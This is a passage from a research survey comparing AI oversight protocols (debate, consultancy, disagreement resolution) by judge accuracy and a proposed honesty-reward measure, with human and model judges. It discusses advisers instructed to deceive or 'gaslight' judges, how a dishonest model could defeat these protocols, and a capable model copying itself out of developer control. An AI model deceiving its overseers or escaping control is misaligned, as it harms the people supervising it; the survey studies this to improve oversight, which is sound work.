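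A neutral judge also removes most of the difference between assigned and open consultancy, because that difference is zero when the judge accepts half of all assigned advice. When the team asked an early version of the debater which answer it would rather defend, it chose the correct one on 66% of questions. With an adviser this accurate, open consultancy would have scored about the same as single consultancy if the judge was neutral, but about 7 points higher if the judge agreed 72% of the time.

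Debate also did 11 points better than accepting the debater's choice. This result is unusual among these experiments, probably because the debater was weak at answering the questions itself. It had been trained to argue rather than to answer questions, while the judge was a much larger model whose only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

### Splitting the nine points

The next table gives accuracy averaged over several stages of the advocates' training. The last two columns split the questions by whether the early debater chose the right answer.

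| Protocol | All questions | Debater's choice right (66%) | Debater's choice wrong (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate's 9-point gain over single consultancy consists of 4 points from the judge hearing a case for each answer, 3 from reading the two cases together, and 2 from whatever else debate adds. Recombining the two groups of questions gives slightly more exact figures of 4.6, 2.9 and 1.5 points.

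Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the effect of training was statistically significant, but they did not test these steps. With 433 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Using the same questions for every protocol makes comparisons more precise, but only if the protocols mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. If two protocols had different outcomes on a fifth of the questions, the margin for the difference between them would still be about 4 points. By that standard, the full 9-point difference is well established, the first step is borderline, and the other two could be due to chance. The real margins are somewhat narrower because the results are averaged over stages of training.

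Debate's lead over double consultancy comes almost entirely from questions the debater would have answered wrongly, where it is 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 points on the rest. This could be debate's main advantage, because a supervisor most needs help when the adviser is mistaken. But that group has only about 147 questions, so by the same calculation the margin of error is about 7 points.

The benefit of a second case also depends on how often a single adviser would have been right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave people either an AI-written explanation for one verdict on a claim or explanations for both verdicts. Adding the opposite explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right.

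If right and wrong explanations are equally common, these figures give 61% for showing one explanation and 64.5% for showing both. The advantage disappears once the single explanation is right more than 60% of the time, so assuming an even split favours showing both. Showing both explanations was also not significantly better than showing people relevant passages without explanation.

A second adviser doesn't always help a model judge either. In a preliminary test on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that double consultancy was no better than a single adviser for one judge and worse for another.

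### Replies that made no difference

To check whether rebuttals mattered, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give only one speech each. These debaters could not answer each other, yet the judge was as accurate as it was after two-speech debates. Longer debates had also shown no benefit in Khan and colleagues' study or in Google DeepMind's nine-task experiment.

The debaters may have been bad at rebuttal. In one published transcript, the fully trained debaters argue about whether a man planned to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. One accuses the other of using a quotation that isn't in the story, and then gives the same quotation as the correct version. The judge could see that both copies were genuine, so the accusation didn't help it choose an answer.

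Replies may be more useful with better debaters and weaker judges. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a weakened judge was more accurate when a critic responded to the solution, and more accurate still when the solution's author could reply to the critic.

When each advocate gives only one speech, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the advocates were trained. The judge was equally accurate in both at the start of training. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant. Some of debate's 2-point lead in the main experiment may therefore come from the debaters' training rather than from their replies to each other.

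### What advocates learn from an opponent

The team trained the debaters without using the correct answers. A debater wrote two versions of a speech, and the debate continued from each. The score of a version was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer at the end. If the scores were *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, training pushed the debater to prefer the first version with probability

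1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−7(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

A speech that left the judge at 70% should thus be preferred with 80% probability to one that left it at 50%, but with only 53% probability to one that left it at 68%. Standard versions of the method use only which speech was better, not by how much.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). If accuracy started about 2 points below its average of 77% and ended about 2 points above it, debate began level with double consultancy and finished about 4 points ahead. The average gap of 2 points would then understate what trained debaters add.

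The consultants also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. By a rough calculation, if accuracy stayed at 68% while the share of consultants the judge believed rose from 36% to 50%, the judge's acceptance of correct advice rose from 54% to 68% and its acceptance of wrong advice rose from 18% to 32%. The judge was fooled nearly twice as often, but its accuracy didn't change because half the advisers were right and half were wrong, so the two increases offset each other exactly.

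After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

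Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent discourages empty persuasion because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one. On this account, debate's main benefit comes during training, and a comparison of finished transcripts would miss much of it. Michael cautioned in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the results show a supervisor becoming more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models that give more accurate answers themselves.

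### Letting the advisers change their minds

Two years later, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used double consultancy as a baseline for both debate and a protocol of their own. They had two different models answer each question and kept the questions on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In a debate, each model defended its original answer for five rounds.

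In disagreement resolution, the new protocol, each adviser reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they disagree and says whose argument is stronger on each. It then keeps its own answer or adopts the other adviser's. The exchange ends when the advisers agree, or after five turns. The judge reads their final positions and can accept or overrule them. The researchers borrowed the idea from human mediation, in which the parties look for the crux, the claim or step on which their disagreement depends.

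The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering over 100 subjects. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advised on 367 questions, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on 253. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. None of the questions had a hidden text.

The abstract gives a judge accuracy of 62.1% for disagreement resolution and 49.2% for debate. The table adds the accuracies for the other baselines, averaged over both pairs of advisers, both judges and all three sets of questions. The figure for the coin toss is calculated.

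| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Gain of debate (49.2%) | Gain of disagreement resolution (62.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 19.6% | +29.6 points | +42.5 points |
| Coin toss between the advisers' answers | 50% | −0.8 points | +12.1 points |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% | −7.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% | −15.4 points | −2.5 points |

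Comparing debate with an unassisted judge makes debate look far more useful than it was. The unassisted judge had to choose from all the options, while a judge with advisers chose between two answers, one of which was always correct. Guessing between those two would be right 50% of the time, and debate did no better. Jiang and colleagues predict something similar in a theorem, which assumes that a judge's choice between two opposed experts approaches random guessing as the judge gets weaker.

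They write that the interactive protocols generally beat double consultancy. Disagreement resolution did so in 9 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, but debate lost to double consultancy in 8 of the 12. Debate won the other four by 3 points or less, and its worst loss was by 23 points.

The protocols differed in more than whether they allowed replies, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of replies. In the published example of double consultancy, the advisers' five turns have different aims, such as repairing weaknesses in the case, answering a sceptical judge and explaining the argument simply. The judges' instructions also varied between protocols.

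The same example shows how a judge can reach the right answer from two unanswered cases. The puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and the question asks for the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7, which leads to (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defended 6, but its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out a 7 and never used the 6. In the debate, Claude pointed out the missing number. In double consultancy, nobody pointed it out, but GPT-4o mini still chose 3/7 because Claude had shown a complete solution. In disagreement resolution, both advisers switched sides on the first turn, each persuaded by the other. They switched back on the second turn and agreed on 3/7 on the third.

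Whether the new protocol, disagreement resolution, beat double consultancy depended on which models were the advisers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, compared with 54.6% for double consultancy. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, compared with 59.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the second pair often agreed on the wrong answer, and disagreement resolution scored about 19 points lower than double consultancy.

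Once the advisers agreed, the judge had almost no influence. GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they had reached agreement, and only 12 disagreements remained for it to settle. Its accuracy was therefore approximately

share of questions on which the advisers agree on the right answer + *q* × share on which they still disagree,

where *q* is how often the judge settles a remaining disagreement correctly. With disagreements at about 2% of questions, a perfect judge and a useless one would score within 2 points of each other unless they overruled agreements. The 62.1% mostly measures how well two models correct each other. An obvious further baseline would be the same discussion with no judge.

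This also explains why the protocol helped weak judges most. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate was about 3 points better with the stronger judges.

Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer scored slightly higher than disagreement resolution, but a supervisor would have to know which adviser was stronger. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on questions selected so that each adviser was right about half the time, which lowers that baseline to 50%. Averaging their results gives 58.8% for disagreement resolution and 42.4% for debate. They did not report results for double consultancy on these questions, so its 5-point deficit in the main experiment may not hold when neither adviser is better than the other.

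Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason sincerely, and say that a dishonest model could defeat both their protocol and debate. Assigned consultancy assumes an insincere adviser in half of the cases. In disagreement resolution, a deceptive adviser would mainly have to persuade the other adviser, because the judge accepts nearly everything the two agree on.

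## Measuring the reward for honesty instead of judge accuracy

Every comparison so far has measured the judge's accuracy. But as Roger pointed out, an adviser in training responds to how much more the judge believes it when it defends one answer instead of the other. At a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed measuring this difference directly. They argued that earlier debate experiments had used both weak baselines and the wrong measure.

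Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to using an unassisted judge as the baseline even when no text is hidden from the judge. Any adviser adds some information or reasoning, and they see no obvious way to adjust for how much. They accept that debate's win over assigned consultancy is worth knowing, but say it shows only the value of hearing both sides and doesn't help researchers rank many protocols or search for the best one.

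A small test supported the doubts about open consultancy, whose score depends on how honest current models happen to be. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to argue on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. When it was also told which answer was correct, it chose that answer every time. Its wrong choices were therefore honest mistakes, which provide little evidence about an adviser that wants to mislead.

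### Scoring the adviser

To apply the new measure, researchers run a protocol twice on the same question. The adviser defends the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. After each run, the judge gives a probability to the answer that the adviser defended. If these probabilities are *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub>, then

agent score difference = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>,

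using natural logarithms. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. They correspond to what Roger called the convincingness of the correct and incorrect sides, and the score is positive exactly when Roger's reward-seeking adviser would choose the truth.

The table applies the formula to four cases. The accuracy column assumes that the same beliefs recur on every question and that the adviser's side is random.

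| Case | *p*<sub>true</sub> | *p*<sub>false</sub> | Judge accuracy | Average belief in the correct answer | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, slightly more convincing when honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 0.29 |
| One adviser, judge trusts everything | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Unassisted judge who leans the right way | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Simultaneous debate between identical debaters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

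The first case resembles Roger's example of a judge who accepts both arguments. The protocol looks useless when measured by judge accuracy, but the adviser still gets a higher reward for telling the truth.

A judge who trusts everything gives the adviser no reason to be honest, so the score is zero. If the adviser chose its own side and was right 90% of the time, this judge's accuracy would rise to 90%, but the score would stay at zero. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky et al., 2026), Claude Opus models played both roles in open consultancy, and the judge agreed with every answer. Its accuracy was 60.8% because the adviser was right that often.

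An unassisted judge ignores the adviser, so the adviser gets the most reward by defending whatever the judge already believes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce its supervisor's answers. They regard the unassisted judge as a fair baseline on this scale, even for hidden texts. The score of 0.41 applies only when the judge favours the right answer, and it becomes −0.41 if the judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6. A judge who is 60% confident on every question, and right on 60% of them, averages 0.08.

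In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the adviser, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The score is then positive exactly when the judge favours the correct answer. This is why the new measure follows judge accuracy for debate but can differ from it for consultancy.

### How much the new measure changes

The departure is smaller than the first case suggests. Much of it comes from reducing the judge's beliefs to yes-or-no verdicts. With a randomly assigned side, the judge's average belief in the correct answer is

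½ + ½(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>),

which is 60% in the first case, not 50%. Average belief therefore already detects that the truth is more convincing.

For their reported results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and stay finite when a probability is zero. Their printed formula for the agent score difference simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), which runs from −2 to 2. The judge's average belief in the true answer is one half plus a quarter of the average agent score difference, so both measures rank protocols in the same order.

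The objection to assigned consultancy also applies to the new measure, because both give equal weight to an honest adviser and a dishonest one. Debate therefore still benefits from always presenting both sides. However, the equal weighting is better justified in the new measure, which compares honesty and dishonesty as options open to the same adviser. In assigned consultancy, the weighting looks like a claim that advisers lie half the time.

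The logarithmic version can produce a different order because it depends on the ratio between the two beliefs. After hearing an adviser defend the answers, a sceptical judge who gives true ones a probability of 0.02 and false ones 0.01 scores 0.69, despite rejecting almost everything. That is more than twice the score of a judge who gives them 0.8 and 0.6. On the Brier scale, the sceptical judge scores 0.02 and the other judge 0.4.

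Elasky and colleagues added a closely related measure to their analysis, Youden's *J*, which comes from medical testing. It equals the judge's rate of accepting correct answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones, or *r* − *f*. Like the agent score difference, it is zero for a judge who always agrees.

### School mathematics, twice

The same three researchers had already tested debate on school mathematics, using judge accuracy as the measure. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa, August 2024) set three criteria for debate: the judge should be more accurate than without help, more accurate than with an assigned consultant, and no less able to supervise as the debaters become more persuasive.

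The study used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and generated a wrong answer with a supporting argument for each. Seven models debated in a single turn before four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate did not consistently beat the unassisted judge and only slightly beat consultancy. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Some judges also seemed to favour models like themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, so persuasiveness ratings depend on which model is judging.

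For the 2025 experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues again used 100 GSM8K problems, now with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator. The researchers wanted to create a gap in tools, whereas earlier experiments had relied on gaps in information or ability.

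The calculator probably mattered little, because the wrong answers were meant to come from misreading the question, which a calculator cannot detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to brainstorm mistakes, draft at least three wrong solutions and keep the most plausible. Its instructions steered it towards misreadings, such as reversing "more" and "less", and away from slips in addition, which an adviser with a calculator would be unlikely to make.

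Besides debate and assigned consultancy, the experiments included a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument and asks no questions. It stands in for training on human ratings. The last column of the table uses the printed Brier formula to convert the reported scores into the judge's average belief.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average belief in the correct answer (calculated) |
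|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, four turns | 1.423 | 86% |
| Debate, sequential, two turns | 1.387 | 85% |
| Debate, simultaneous, two turns | 1.383 | 85% |
| Debate, sequential, four turns | 1.366 | 84% |
| Unassisted judge | 1.235 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions (Propaganda) | 1.229 | 81% |
| Assigned consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% |

Debate ranked first in every version, and neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference. Debate's advantage over the unassisted judge is three to five percentage points of belief. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so a difference this small could be due to chance, even though every protocol used the same questions. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative.

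The unassisted judge may also have been weaker than necessary. The prompt told GPT-4o mini to reply with only the letter of its chosen answer, so it couldn't write out its reasoning first. A judge reading a debate saw worked reasoning before answering. Some of debate's advantage could come from having the steps written down, and a judge that wrote out its own solution first would have been a harder baseline to beat.

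Judges with a consultant did much worse than judges with no adviser or judges who read a single argument, and the gap is far too large to be noise. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation lets the consultant "gaslight" the judge. But human judges at New York University learned to expose GPT-4's lies by asking it questions, so the effect may depend on who the judge is.

The advisers' instructions also differed. Advisers in debates and in Propaganda had to look for a plausible reading of the question that made their answer right. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The comparison therefore changed both the adviser's freedom to mislead and the judge's opportunity to ask questions, and either change could explain the fall from 1.229 to about 0.3.

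### From a score to behaviour

A small positive score might be enough to produce an honest adviser, or it might not. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model the adviser's choice with a formula in which the probability of arguing for the truth is

1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*D*/β</sup>),

where *D* is the agent score difference and β determines how weakly the adviser responds to reward. They set β to 1. Applied to the average scores, this gives an adviser that argues for the truth 81% of the time under the best version of debate and 57% under the worst version of consultancy. If β were 0.1, consultancy's figure would be 94%. Nobody measured β, and Roger's case for open consultancy relies on training being sensitive to small differences.

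The researchers use the same formula to estimate how well the judge would do once the adviser's choices responded to the reward. The estimates rank the protocols in nearly the same order. On a scale where 0 is perfect, debate scores about −0.15, the unassisted judge −0.24, Propaganda −0.34 and consultancy between −0.55 and −0.63. Propaganda scores clearly below the unassisted judge, although the two had almost equal agent score differences.

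They also found that more capable advisers had higher agent score differences in debate, but not in consultancy, which they present as a replication of the trend reported by Khan and colleagues. They measured capability by the average reward an adviser would earn under the formula. In a simultaneous debate, that reward and the agent score difference are both calculated from the judge's belief in the correct answer. If this belief rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the agent score difference rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the adviser's expected reward rises from −0.36 to −0.29. Part of the trend may therefore result from how the two measures are calculated. Khan and colleagues had rated their debaters in a separate tournament, which avoids this problem, and tested 20 of them instead of five.

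A protocol can have a high average score even if it rewards lying more than honesty on some questions. Suppose one protocol scores 1 on 60% of questions and −0.5 on the rest, while another scores 0.2 on every question. The first has the higher average, 0.4 compared with 0.2. But an adviser that knew its reward on each question would lie on 40% of them under the first protocol and on none under the second. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the worst scores in future work, because a single piece of vulnerable code that passes review could let a very capable model copy itself out of its developer's control.

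### Advisers that lie on request

Measuring *p*<sub>false</sub> requires someone to defend a false answer, and these experiments ask a model to do it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on how well a model imitates dishonesty. If the model lies clumsily, as GPT-4 did in 2023, *p*<sub>false</sub> is too low, and the protocol appears to reward honesty more than it would with a skilled liar.

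*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that, across three open-weight models and eight subject areas, models deceived more often when instructed to than when they weren't. This held whichever model graded the transcripts. The result concerns how often models deceive, not how convincingly, but it shows that instructions don't reproduce the deception that emerges without them, which is a reason for caution about using instructed deception as an imitation.

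The judge's expectations about how often the adviser would lie also matter. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that their measure, unlike judge accuracy in consultancy, needs no assumption about this, but the judge may well make one. Recchia and colleagues point out that an even split between right and wrong advice cannot show whether people become too trusting once they know that a model is usually right.

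Even a perfectly rational judge would respond to such knowledge. Suppose the judge with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, or odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, thinks the adviser's side was random. If the judge instead knows that the adviser is right 90% of the time, both odds increase ninefold, and the beliefs become 0.97 and 0.93. The agent score difference falls from 0.29 to 0.04 with the same arguments. A score from an experiment in which the judge expects lies may therefore overstate the reward for honesty in ordinary use, unless the judge follows Roger's advice and scores each argument as if the side had been random.

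The agent score difference measures the reward for honesty given the arguments a fixed model makes now, but training on that reward would change those arguments. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* instead measures the accuracy of the adviser's own answers after researchers have selected them for the judge's approval.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested both the measurement and the training. Its method, peer prediction, rates a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict other models' answers. A truthful and informative answer should help more than a misleading one, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.

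The researchers gave copies of one model honest or deceptive instructions, then compared how well peer prediction and a judge model that simply rated each answer could identify the honest copies. The judge model arrangement is close to Propaganda. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. Propaganda's good score on school mathematics may therefore not hold with a wider size gap between adviser and judge.

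For the training test, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training on peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less. The deception was still artificial, but the researchers had trained it into the model instead of requesting it in a prompt. They also measured whether the reward removed it.

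## Human judges compared with their own first judgment

Khan and colleagues estimated how well people would do without help by running a later test on different questions. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used a before-and-after design instead. Each judge answers a question, goes through a debate or consultancy, and then answers the question again. The first answer is the unassisted baseline, and the gain is the change in accuracy.

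Because the same person answers the same question twice, differences in ability and difficulty largely cancel out. Researchers can also see in which direction people changed their minds. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the protocol corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Then

gain = (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

If a protocol corrects 40% of judges' wrong answers and makes 15% of their right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points for judges who start at 50% but falls by 4 points for judges who start at 80%. Gains are therefore hard to compare between groups with different initial accuracy.

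The design also can't show why an answer changed. Judges may read the question more carefully the second time, reconsider their answer or guess again. If a group of guessers gets an unlucky 42% right at first, guessing again will bring its score back to about 50%. To separate such effects from the protocol's, researchers need a comparison group that also answers twice, but without the protocol.

Comparing judges with their own first answers also does not show how much the adviser knew. In an experiment that did not involve debate, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people estimated whether the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI system's recommendation and estimated again. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but the recommendations were right 76.3% of the time, so people would have scored about 10 percentage points higher by always accepting them.

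### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, applied the design to COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 judges in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges rated claims as true or false, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

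GPT-4o played the consultant in 448 consultancy sessions and both debaters in 448 debates. It could cite reliable and misleading web sources, which the judges could not consult. Each exchange lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, and it was correct in 49% of the consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate: first → final answer | Consultancy: first → final answer | Gain of debate over first answer | Gain of debate over consultancy |
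|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | +6.9 points | +10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | +6.9 points | +15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | +7.0 points | +4.7 points |

Debate's gain in accuracy is about 3 points larger when measured against consultancy than against the judges' first answers. Just over one point of that difference arises because consultancy lowered judges' accuracy, and nearly two because the consultancy group's first answers were less accurate than the debate group's. By a calculation from the published breakdown, consultants led judges to correct 79 answers and spoil 85, a net loss small enough that chance could easily produce it.

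Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that debate helped mainstream judges most holds only in comparison with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points over judges' own first answers among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5 among sceptics. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics 61%. The contrast between the groups is uncertain, because a test of whether prior belief changed debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

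The experiment's design probably favoured debate. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Using the judges' first answers as the baseline corrects for what they already knew about COVID-19, but not for their practice at judging or their skill at weighing arguments.

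The judges believed 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. At those rates, a consultant who was right 52% of the time would have left the judges' accuracy at its starting level, one who was right 70% of the time would have matched debate, and one who was right 90% of the time would have raised the judges' accuracy to 79%. GPT-4o might well have been right 90% of the time if it had chosen which side to argue, but the researchers didn't test this.

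Consultancy made the judges' confidence less accurate. The researchers scored confidence by its average squared error, so lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would get 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, a worse score than judges would have got by always saying 50%.

### An adviser who is usually right

People who evaluate a capable model normally know that it is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues think this knowledge could undermine a protocol before it begins. In their example, an evaluator must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being aligned with human values. The evaluator knows or can guess what the model will say, and may already be inclined to believe it because it is competent at other things. They call this an implicit consultancy effect.

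Assigned consultancy can't test for this effect, so Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and tested whether simple additions improved on its advice alone.

In the first study, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5 about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave their own answers before talking to the model. Each got four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

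First answers were right 55% of the time and final answers 71%, a gain of 16 points. The model itself was right 75% of the time, so the final answers were 4 points worse than the model's. People who only talked to the model reached 69%, and those who had also read the two arguments reached 73%, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments seemed to help on questions that the model had answered wrongly, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

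The model was wrong on 192 of the questions put to participants, who got 72 of those right. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them. Participants therefore overcame about one in five of the model's 192 errors by questioning it.

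These figures imply that participants believed the model about 82% of the time when it was right and 62.5% of the time when it was wrong. The judges of the COVID-19 claims believed their consultants at almost the same rates, 84% and 63%, but their final accuracy was 60%, compared with 71% for the participants who used the model. Nearly all of that difference comes from the advisers' accuracy, which was 75% for the model and 49% for the consultants.

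In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested looking up to check its answer.

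The lists made no significant difference to final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The lists may not have been good enough, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

AI assistance looks much better when participants' final answers are compared with their own first estimates. On average, those estimates gave the correct answer a probability of only about 53%, converting from the log odds that Recchia and colleagues report, while final accuracy was 74%. Ten other people answered the same questions with only a web search and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but their results suggest that participants could have made most of the improvement through research alone.

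After 20 minutes of online research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This still happened when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. People who found support for any part of the model's reasoning may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

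When they wrote the paper, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. The COVID-19 experiment was not such a test, because its consultants could not choose which side to argue.

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc try to make ordinary consultancy, in which a user reviews one model's answer, safer by adding checks rather than an opponent. The user accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks. If a conference schedule has to meet *J* requirements, for example, the user can check one at random. A schedule that violates a requirement will then fail with a probability of at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the model is. Their proofs allow for human mistakes in checking, but whoever applies the method has to supply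 the error rate. Their simulations can't provide it, because a second model took the user's place.

### People and models judging Claude Opus 4.5

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a before-and-after comparison with a much stronger adviser. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, and the judges were lay people and eight AI models. Neither the judges nor the adviser had a source text, so the adviser's arguments had to draw on its training.

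The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Judges chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant over three rounds, and chose again. The consultant defended each statement in a separate run, so it was wrong in half of them.

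Carro and colleagues also asked people about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it, so that a debate could both correct mistakes and create them. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (*p* = 0.028). Among 80 others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change that was not statistically significant. Accuracy after debate was 16 points higher than in the group's first answers but only 9 points higher than after consultancy, the reverse of the pattern in the COVID-19 experiment. This happened because the debate group's first answers were 10 points less accurate than the consultancy group's.

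That low initial accuracy may have been partly due to chance. In a variation, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Their final accuracy was almost the same, at 58.4%, but the apparent gain was only about 8 points because their first answers had been right 50.6% of the time.

Two more groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with other judges. Adding their pre-discussion answers to those of the original 92 people gives a sample of 324, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5, is a better estimate than 16. With the larger sample, debate's lead over consultancy is also about 10 points, but its margin of error is about 12 because the consultancy group had only 80 people.

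The next table uses the combined figures and splits the changes of answer in both studies. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Experiment | First answer | Final answer | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 46% | 31% |
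| Carro and colleagues, debate | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
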